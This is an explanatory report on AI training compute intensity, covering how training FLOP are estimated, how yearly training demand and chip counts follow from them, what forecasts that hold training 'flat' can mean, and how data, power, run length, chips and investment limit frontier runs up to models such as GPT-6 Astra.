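# Training compute intensity: will it rise or fall, and should forecasts hold training demand flat?

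## What training compute intensity is, and what "flat" can mean

Training compute intensity is the amount of computation used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It matters for forecasts of demand for AI chips, data centres and electricity, because developers divide the same machines between training models and serving users. Better algorithms lower it by letting a developer reach a given capability with less computation. Larger models and longer training raise it, as does developers' habit of using each saving to train a more capable model. It is hard to say which effects will be larger over the next few years, so a forecaster may decide to hold training flat. Whether that assumption is cautious or bold depends on which quantity is held flat and the unit used to measure it.

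### Training, inference and FLOP

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for good values for these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a very large amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it, while an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Everything after that is post-training. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is usually more prediction of the same kind on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that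 scored well. Developers do not all divide the stages in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open model from the AI company Reflection, describes a "midtraining" stage between pre-training and post-training, which this report counts as post-training.

Once training ends, the developer runs the model to answer users' requests. Running a trained model is called inference. RL also involves a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

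Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is a number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second, used to describe a chip's speed. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes about 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI.

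From here on, C stands for the FLOP used in one model's final training run, including both pre-training and post-training. It excludes the experiments, trial runs and abandoned models that came before that run. Denain and Wu (2026) draw the same boundary in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and they count shared pre-training once when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises one of the harder cases, in which a large model generates training data for a smaller one. This report does not include the compute that trained the larger model in the smaller model's total.

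### Counting the operations in one model

Where a developer does not publish C, an outsider can often estimate the pre-training part from the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a rule of thumb that is still in use. Let N be the number of parameters. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for code, explains, the algorithm has to compute gradients for the inputs of each layer as well as for its weights. The total is 2N + 4N =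 6N FLOP per token, and over T training tokens:

pre-training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

Researchers usually call this the 6ND rule, where D is the number of tokens, but D means something else below. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article on the European Commission's rules for AI developers, gives 7.5e22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, as the rule predicts.

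In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so N must be the number of active parameters. Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its developers pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 7.2e25 FLOP, which is more than twenty times too high.

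Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. For Beam, this is about 4.7e10 FLOP per token. A developer who serves three times as many tokens as the model was trained on has therefore used as much compute on serving as on pre-training.

The rule leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare each token with others in the same text. This compute grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues worked with passages of 1,024 tokens, where the omission hardly mattered, but models now train on much longer ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of faster training methods, puts the total for a model of 8 billion parameters and passages of 8,192 tokens at 57.9 billion FLOP per token. Attention accounts for 12.9 billion of this, adding 29% to the 6N term. The method in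 *CWM* counts only half of the comparisons, because a token doesn't need to be compared with later ones, and would reduce the addition to 14%.

6 × N × T also doesn't cover RL, in which the model generates text as well as training on it. In that case, compute can be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the training achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly to waiting for data or for each other. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter training data, cites a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s for it in the common 16-bit number format, which most people round to 1e15. The study reports 5.58e14 FLOP/s in its own runs, a utilisation of 56%. Another example in PPC Land's article, 370,000 hours on H100 chips for 6.5e23 FLOP, implies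 a utilisation of about one half.

Large runs often do worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a target above 40% for training. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and even less for RL. The 40% used in the calculations below is therefore reasonable for a well-run pre-training job and probably generous for everything else.

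### From one model to a year of training

C describes a single model, whereas the demand for chips depends on everything that developers train in a year. Let D be yearly training demand in FLOP, n the number of final runs a year, and k the compute that goes into experiments for each unit of compute in final runs. Then

D = n × C × (1 + k)

This holds by definition, with C and k as averages over the year's runs. "R&D compute" is slightly broader than D because it also includes generating training data. Neither includes serving users.

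Suppose a developer makes two final runs a year of 5e26 FLOP each and uses three times as much compute on experiments as on final runs (k = 3). Then D = 2 × 5e26 × 4 = 4e27 FLOP a year. These numbers are illustrative, but k = 3 is plausible, since final runs took less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

If C halves to 2.5e26 and the developer uses the freed compute to train four models a year instead of two, demand is still 4e27. Demand is also unchanged if the developer still trains two models but k rises from 3 to 7. Compute per model can therefore fall without training demand falling, and this has probably happened at least once. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, in a period when the company's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion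 a year.

Dividing D by the FLOP one chip delivers in a year gives the number of chips needed. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so a chip with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% delivers about 1.26e22 FLOP in a year. A D of 4e27 FLOP therefore requires roughly 320,000 chips, or twice as many at 20% utilisation.

Fleets contain many kinds of chips, so analysts state their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calculates a 16-bit peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s for each of the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems. About 128,000 of these chips would therefore do the same work. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025.

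The 320,000 is an average over the year, so it does not give the cluster size a developer needs at any one time. A single 5e26 FLOP run that has to finish in 90 days occupies about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

### Four things that can stay flat

A forecaster who holds training demand flat may mean that its level stays constant. D is then 4e27 FLOP every year, and practically all growth in AI compute goes to inference.

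Another reading is that training keeps a constant share of all AI compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this assumption for the early years: training runs take 40% of a leading company's compute in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over the same years the company's total rises from 2.5e27 to 4e28 FLOP a year. Training runs therefore grow sixteenfold, from 1e27 to 1.6e28, while their share does not move at all. (Dean lists experiments and data generation separately, so his category is narrower than D.)

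A forecaster can also hold the growth rate constant. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of regularly updated statistics. At that rate, it would grow 25-fold in two years. The trend is for compute per model, so D grows at the same rate only if n and k stay constant.

Finally, compute per model may stay constant. Even with C fixed at 5e26, for example, demand rises if developers train more models or run more experiments for each.

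The table applies all four to the developer in the example. It assumes that the 4e27 FLOP is 40% of the company's compute at the start and that the company's total quadruples each year, as Dean's does.

| What stays flat | Further assumption | D after two years (FLOP a year) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | none | 4e27 | 320,000 |
| Amount per model | n rises from 2 to 4, k stays at 3 | 8e27 | 630,000 |
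| Share | none | 6.4e28 | 5.1 million |
| Growth rate | D grows fivefold each year | 1e29 | 7.9 million |

The highest result is 25 times the lowest. The assumptions are also usually incompatible with one another. If total compute quadruples in a year and training keeps its share, n × C × (1 + k) must also quadruple. With C fixed, the whole increase must come from more models or more experiments. A constant growth rate can't continue indefinitely if it exceeds the growth of total compute. In the table's example, training would need all the company's chips after about four years.

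### Flat in which unit

Even a constant level is ambiguous until the forecaster names a unit, because chips improve. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026 version) reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would correspond to only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) pairs the 40% with a doubling every two years. Those figures agree, so 40% is the better reading.

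At that rate, a developer who trains on constant power gets 1.4 times as many FLOP each year, and more than five times as many after five years. Holding FLOP constant instead takes 29% less power each year, and less than a fifth of the original amount after five years. A forecast of flat training can therefore mean that electricity demand stays steady or that it falls steeply. These figures assume that the whole fleet is as efficient as the newest chips, but real fleets also contain older chips, so their average efficiency lags.

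Dean projects slower efficiency gains. He assumes about 1,000 watts of data-centre power for an H100, 1,700 watts for a B200 and some 3,300 watts for the R200 of 2027–28. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and he projects that the R200 will be six times as fast as the H100. On those numbers, the example's 4e27 FLOP a year takes about 320 megawatts on H100s, 220 on B200s and 175 on R200s. Efficiency therefore rises by 81% over roughly four years, whereas growth of 40% a year would nearly quadruple it. If FLOP stay constant, power use still falls, but much more slowly than it would with 40% annual gains.

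OpenAI's fleet is closer to the faster trend. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, its power capacity rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power capacity grew nearly tenfold and computing power about seventeenfold, so computing power per watt rose by roughly a third each year. This is a weak check because Epoch AI modelled the chip numbers partly from the power figures.

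Performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI, so a constant chip budget buys about 50% more computing power each year. The FLOP is not a perfectly fixed unit either, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the FLOP in a run on the same chips in the same time. The conversions above all use 16-bit speeds.

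### The direction of C, and what to do without knowing it

Whether training compute per model, C, rises or falls depends largely on how developers use better algorithms. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of training compute yields relative to a base year, and let E = A × C be effective compute. When A doubles, a developer can keep E the same and halve C, or keep C the same and double E. The developer can also raise C, if the better return on compute makes a larger run worth paying for. The rate of algorithmic improvement alone therefore does not determine whether C rises or falls.

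The other question is what a forecaster should do when it is unclear whether training compute intensity will rise or fall. The forecaster could hold some quantity flat, extend the past trend, or carry a range of outcomes through the calculation. Holding a quantity flat is still a prediction. In the example above, where the company's total compute quadruples each year, a constant level of training demand implies that training's share will drop from 40% to 2.5% within two years.

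## How much compute frontier training runs have used, and what limits larger ones

Training compute per model, C, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest runs in the industry. It grew much more slowly between 2023 and 2025 for the models that led the capability rankings. Nearly all of these figures are outsiders' estimates, because the leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of data they train on.

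### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

GPT-3 took about 3.2e23 FLOP to train, calculated as 6 × N × T from the 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion training tokens (T) that OpenAI disclosed in 2020. OpenAI disclosed neither number for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the usual estimate of 2e25 FLOP is based on the hardware used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article on the apparent pause in scaling, cites leaked data that the run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, which puts the A100's peak at about 3.3e14 FLOP/s. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would deliver 6.8e25 FLOP in 95 days. At 30% utilisation they would deliver 2e25, and at 40%, 2.7e25.

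The first model known to have used more than 1e26 FLOP came almost two years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above that level. Indirect evidence puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, above it too. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's next model, Grok 4, which cost around $500 million and took about 5e26 FLOP, or roughly 1e18 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would have used 2e26 FLOP if it cost $200 million and 4e26 if it cost $400 million.

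Grok 4 came out in July 2025. A year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

| Model | Release | C (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | published size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | leaked chip count and duration |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | above 1e26 | Epoch AI's dataset |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | above 1e26, perhaps 2e26 to 4e26 | cost comparison with Grok 4 |
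| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2x a year. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so measuring from it slightly understates the trend. Epoch AI instead fits a line through the models that were among the five largest when they came out, and estimates growth of 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, the low end of that interval multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the high end by nearly 7,800.

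Release dates only roughly indicate when models were trained. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, seven months before its public release. If training compute grows 5x a year, it grows 2.6x in seven months.

### How wrong the estimates can be

A hardware-based estimate is the product of four numbers, so their errors multiply too. If an outsider knows the exact chip count but can only place the duration between two and four months and the utilisation between 20% and 40%, the highest estimate is four times the lowest. If the outsider also doesn't know whether the developer used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, the highest estimate is eight times the lowest.

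Estimates do disagree by that much. Transformer reports that some observers credited xAI with a run of 1e27 FLOP while others put its largest run closer to 1e26, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 for Grok 4 lies between them. Any entry in the table above could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but such errors are far too small to explain the 1,600-fold rise.

Missing models are harder to deal with than wrong numbers. Epoch AI's dataset covers notable models that their developers have announced, but it has no compute figure for many of them. In 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models and could estimate compute for 44. "Largest known run" therefore means the largest run whose compute outsiders could estimate. If the 5x trend had continued from Grok 4, some developer would have trained a model with 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. Epoch AI knew of no such model, which could mean that growth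 slowed or that developers became more secretive, and it isn't possible to tell which from the dataset alone.

### The best models were smaller than the largest

In September 2025 Epoch AI reported that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6e25 FLOP. Tripling in two and a half years is growth of 1.6x a year, while growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56.

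Both findings can be true because the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat competitors' best models. Evaluators also did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

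A forecaster who assumes that every model uses as much training compute as the industry's record run will overstate training demand. Someone who looked only at the most popular models of 2023 to 2025 would have understated it, concluding that training had nearly stopped growing.

The leading models may have begun to catch up at the end of 2025. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. The guess is based on the clusters available in 2024, not on anything the companies disclosed, so it deserves less weight than the estimates above.

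### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Another step of that size would have put GPT-5 at 1e27 FLOP or more, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not confirmed a figure for either model, and Epoch AI inferred its explanation from prices, release dates and what was publicly known about training methods.

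Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with an example in which GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, and these methods made extra post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training now improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training did. In the example, tripling post-training costs another $4 million and tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, so a developer with a limited budget would choose to triple post-training.

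Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still match the old performance. The $202 million model would then need $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. These round numbers illustrate the mechanism, and the $22 million total is not an estimate of GPT-5's cost. Epoch AI derived the tenfold saving from limited data and warns that it varies by benchmark. The $200 million pre-training figure is also rough, because Epoch AI elsewhere expected GPT-4.5's cost to be near Grok 4's $500 million.

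This explains why OpenAI could build a better model with less compute. It does not explain why the company didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get the benefit of both. Epoch AI's answer is that it lacked time, experiments and data:

- Post-training of this kind takes a lot of trial and error. Each trial on a larger model is slower and dearer, because the model has to run through many tasks before anyone can see whether a change helped.
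- It also needs a large supply of good tasks and examples, which people have to design and collect.
- OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and customers had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. A new pre-training run alone would have taken months.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which may have influenced the decision. Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

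Benchmark results don't fit very well with a simpler explanation common at the time, that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 did disappoint many users, and You believes OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. But according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, ten times the compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on these two tests. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models also differ in algorithms and data, but it gives no sign that returns had collapsed; instead, the alternative to larger pre-training runs had become cheaper.

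That alternative could stay cheap only for a while. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. In the example, $2 million becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. Tripling post-training would then cost as much as tripling pre-training used to. Epoch AI therefore thought developers would favor the alternative for little more than a year, and predicted that "GPT-6" would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It added that this prediction might be wrong if good pre-training data or post-training tasks proved harder to find than it expected.

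### GPT-6 Astra and the prediction

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run. OpenAI said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the AI chips that Nvidia sells) at its Stargate site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, the run used more than GPT-4.5, which was also an OpenAI model, so the prediction was right.

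It is unclear how much larger Astra's run was. OpenAI has published no FLOP figure, and no outside group appears to have published an estimate. Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture with Stratechery. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

GPT-6 Astra's training compute can still be roughly estimated. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training duration of 90 to 120 days but cites no source for it. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 1e20 FLOP per second, or 7.8e26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.0e27 in 120. Utilisation of 25% would lower the bottom of the range to about 5e26, and 8-bit arithmetic would raise the top to about 2e27.

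Even this covers only part of C. Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Reinforcement learning would add more compute.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Astra trained on about 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72", by which he must have meant GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took him to mean server racks, which would overstate the GPU count 72-fold because each rack holds 72 GPUs. Each rack also draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need 14 gigawatts, many times what any existing site can supply.

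On the central figures, Astra's pre-training took 8e26 to 1e27 FLOP, about two to five times as much as GPT-4.5 and 40 to 50 times as much as GPT-4. Compute therefore grew about 3x a year after GPT-4. The 5x-a-year industry trend would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by about 270 over the same three and a half years, to more than 5e27 FLOP. Astra would still fall short of that if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI has gone back to larger runs, as Epoch AI said it would, but its compute has probably grown more slowly than the industry trend.

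A companion forecast did less well, and may have failed. In 2025, You expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, but Astra's may have reached that size in 2026. There is even less evidence about the other leading models of 2026. Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list in July, so Epoch had no estimate above 5e26 FLOP for any model released in the first half of the year.

### What a run of 1e29 FLOP would take

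Epoch AI extrapolates growth of 4x to 5x a year and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP. It describes this as 1,000 times the compute of "today's leading models", which is consistent with a typical leading model of 2025 using around 1e26 FLOP. The projection is 200 times the compute used for Grok 4 and about 100 times the rough estimate for Astra's pre-training.

If Astra's run used 1e27 FLOP, training compute would need to grow only 2.9x a year, less than the 5x trend, to reach the target of 1e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Several things could prevent even this slower growth.

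### Data

Under the 6 × N × T rule, using more pre-training compute requires a larger model, a larger dataset or both. Enlarging only the model brings diminishing returns. If both grow in proportion, 200 times the compute requires about 14 times as many tokens.

Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7x a year, and Epoch AI thinks developers could exhaust publicly available text before 2027. It still doesn't expect data to stop the trend before 2030, because developers can also train on images, video and audio, and can use models to generate synthetic data. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result. For example, a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program keeps the correct solutions, and a later model trains on them. Developers can thus use compute to produce data, and problems with checkable answers become the scarce input.

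That argument is plausible for mathematics and programming but weaker for subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI itself lists a shortage of good text and of reinforcement-learning tasks among the reasons its forecast might fail. Astra is a little evidence that the shortage was not yet limiting training runs, since OpenAI made the largest run in its history and used its 100,000 GPUs for pre-training. But OpenAI has not said how many tokens it used or how many of them a model wrote.

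A data shortage would also have a mixed effect on training demand. Pre-training runs might stop growing, which would hold C down, but developers would then use more compute to produce synthetic data outside the final run.

### Power

With the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, Epoch AI projected the power draw of the largest individual training runs in a white paper, *Scaling Intelligence*. The method is to take the growth in training compute and divide out whatever lets a developer get more FLOP from the same power:

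growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year. Energy efficiency has improved 40% a year for leading chips and 26% a year for a broader set. Training runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, and Epoch AI expects this to slow to between 10% and 20%. Dividing compute growth of 4.5x by efficiency growth of 1.4x and run-length growth of 1.15x gives power growth of about 2.8x a year. Epoch AI also extended the historical trend in the power of training clusters, which is 2.2x a year. The published range for power growth is 2.2x to 2.9x a year.

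The largest runs drew a little over 100 megawatts when Epoch AI made the projection. At these rates, a single run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, somewhat less than five years later. One gigawatt can power roughly a million US homes.

Astra allows a rough check of the projection. At 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, 100,000 GPUs draw about 190 megawatts. Infobae multiplies by 1.5 for cooling and other overheads, which would bring the total to 290 megawatts. One year of projected growth from 100 megawatts gives 220 to 290, so OpenAI's run seems to use about as much power as projected. Huang has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for the next model, which Infobae estimates would draw 1.2 gigawatts. He gave no date, and OpenAI might not use all of them for one run.

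We can also check the 2030 figure by using the same numbers to estimate power from compute. A run with 100 times Astra's compute and the same length, on chips that had become 40% more efficient each year until the end of 2030, would need about 24 times Astra's power, or roughly 5 to 7 gigawatts. This is in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

These projections describe what developers would want. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether utilities and builders could supply the power, and it says that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. It finds the lower end consistent with the multi-gigawatt data centres that companies have already announced. An earlier Epoch AI study examined power bottlenecks and concluded that growth of 4x a year could continue to 2030, with a run of more than 5 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* has a slightly lower growth rate, 2.1x a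 year for frontier training and inference combined, which largely restates the historical trend.

In the nearer term, the limit is the size of individual sites. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would take 4.7e27 FLOP. A 5x-a-year trend starting from Grok 4 reaches that level around the end of 2026, but Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for 1.2e28 FLOP in 90 days, but the trend would reach 2.8e28 by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so developers can't do much to change this before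 late 2028.

Developers can get around the power limit at a single site by connecting several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, across several clusters. This is less efficient than training in one place, but no single power connection limits the size of the run. The other way is to train for longer. Hyperion would need about seven months to deliver 2.8e28 FLOP.

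### Length of run

Seven months is close to the longest run that makes economic sense. The reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who starts a run is largely committed to those available at the start. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A run of length L has to begin L before that date. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the run starts with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than what will exist at the end. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

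L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. A shorter run wastes machine time, and a longer one locks in technology that is too old.

Epoch AI uses median estimates of 3x a year for progress in algorithms and 1.35x a year for chip performance per dollar. These give g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year, so the longest sensible run, L, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. L depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, L falls below six months.

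In Epoch AI's data on 38 large language models, training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, runs reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In another Epoch AI analysis, the limit is a full year and runs reach it around 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute drops from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers add chips faster.

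The flagship models are probably no longer on this trend. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days in 2022. After four years of 1.4x annual growth, a run would last about a year, but Astra's reportedly took 90 to 120 days. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Competition is a likely reason, since a company that needs a new model every few months can't wait nine months for one run to finish. If OpenAI's runs have stopped getting longer, the slowdown that Epoch AI dates to 2027 has already happened there, and that may be part of why Astra falls below the 5x line.

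### Chips and money

A shortage of chips was probably the main limit on GPT-5's training compute. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, likely more. OpenAI would have had to take around half its GPUs away from users and experiments for three months, which Josh You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible". Using 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have required about 800,000 H100s for months.

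By the end of 2025, OpenAI had much more room for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated its fleet at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and 100,000 Blackwell chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, would be 15% of that. The drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore looks like a delay while data centres were being built. Josh You also calculated how fast capacity would have to grow to resume the earlier pace of scaling. Increasing training compute 100-fold every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth.

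The world's stock of AI chips limits how large any developer's training run can be. Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it is under way, and expects that total to grow 2.3x a year. If the largest run grows 4.5x a year, its share roughly doubles annually, and after four years one company would be using 37% of the world's AI computing power to train a single model. On these figures, growth in the largest run has to slow towards growth in the total stock of chips by around 2030 at the latest.

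The financial limit depends on what investors will accept. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5x a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, that implies compute growth of 5.2x a year, in line with the trend. Other estimates of yearly cost growth are lower. *AI in 2030* gives 2.5x. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to track the record cost of a training run and finds that it has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, or 2.7x a year if Grok 4 set the latest record.

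The cost of a run is much smaller than the cost of the machines it runs on. Infobae puts Astra's run at $500 million to $1 billion, by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50. The company that owns the cluster has to pay for all of it in advance and recovers most of the money through later runs and by serving users. For 2030, Epoch AI considers three sizes for the largest training cluster:

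| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | progress disappoints, and investment levels off once builders finish the current sites |
| Median | $200 billion | investment keeps growing about 3x a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | investors expect AI to automate much of the economy |

Epoch AI's investment projections depend partly on power constraints. It first tried higher investment in the median and aggressive scenarios, but reduced it after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity. It also checked the projections against forecasts from 13 of its own staff, so they partly reflect in-house judgement.

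Of these projections, the conservative scenario comes closest to flat training because investment in the largest cluster stops growing, but C still rises. If $200 billion corresponds to 1e29 FLOP, a $30 billion cluster could train a model with about 1.5e28 FLOP in the same time, roughly 15 times the central estimate for Astra's pre-training. With spending constant after that, cheaper computing would continue to increase the size of the largest run by up to 50% a year.

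## Why better algorithms can lower or raise training compute

Chips, power and money limit how large a training run can be, but a developer also has to want a run of that size. The compute that developers choose to use for their best new models can rise even as better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a fixed capability.

Two models from 2025 show that the compute needed for a given score can fall far below that of the largest training run. xAI's Grok 4, released in July, took about 5e26 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released less than three months later, took about 3.8e24. Both scored at least 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, according to data Scher (2025) compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The compute needed for that score had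 fallen about 130-fold, while Grok 4's training run was still the largest known.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, over a longer period, the compute required for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000x while training compute at the frontier grew by nearly 5,000x. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers added a factor of only 7.5 at the frontier.

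### How fast efficiency has improved

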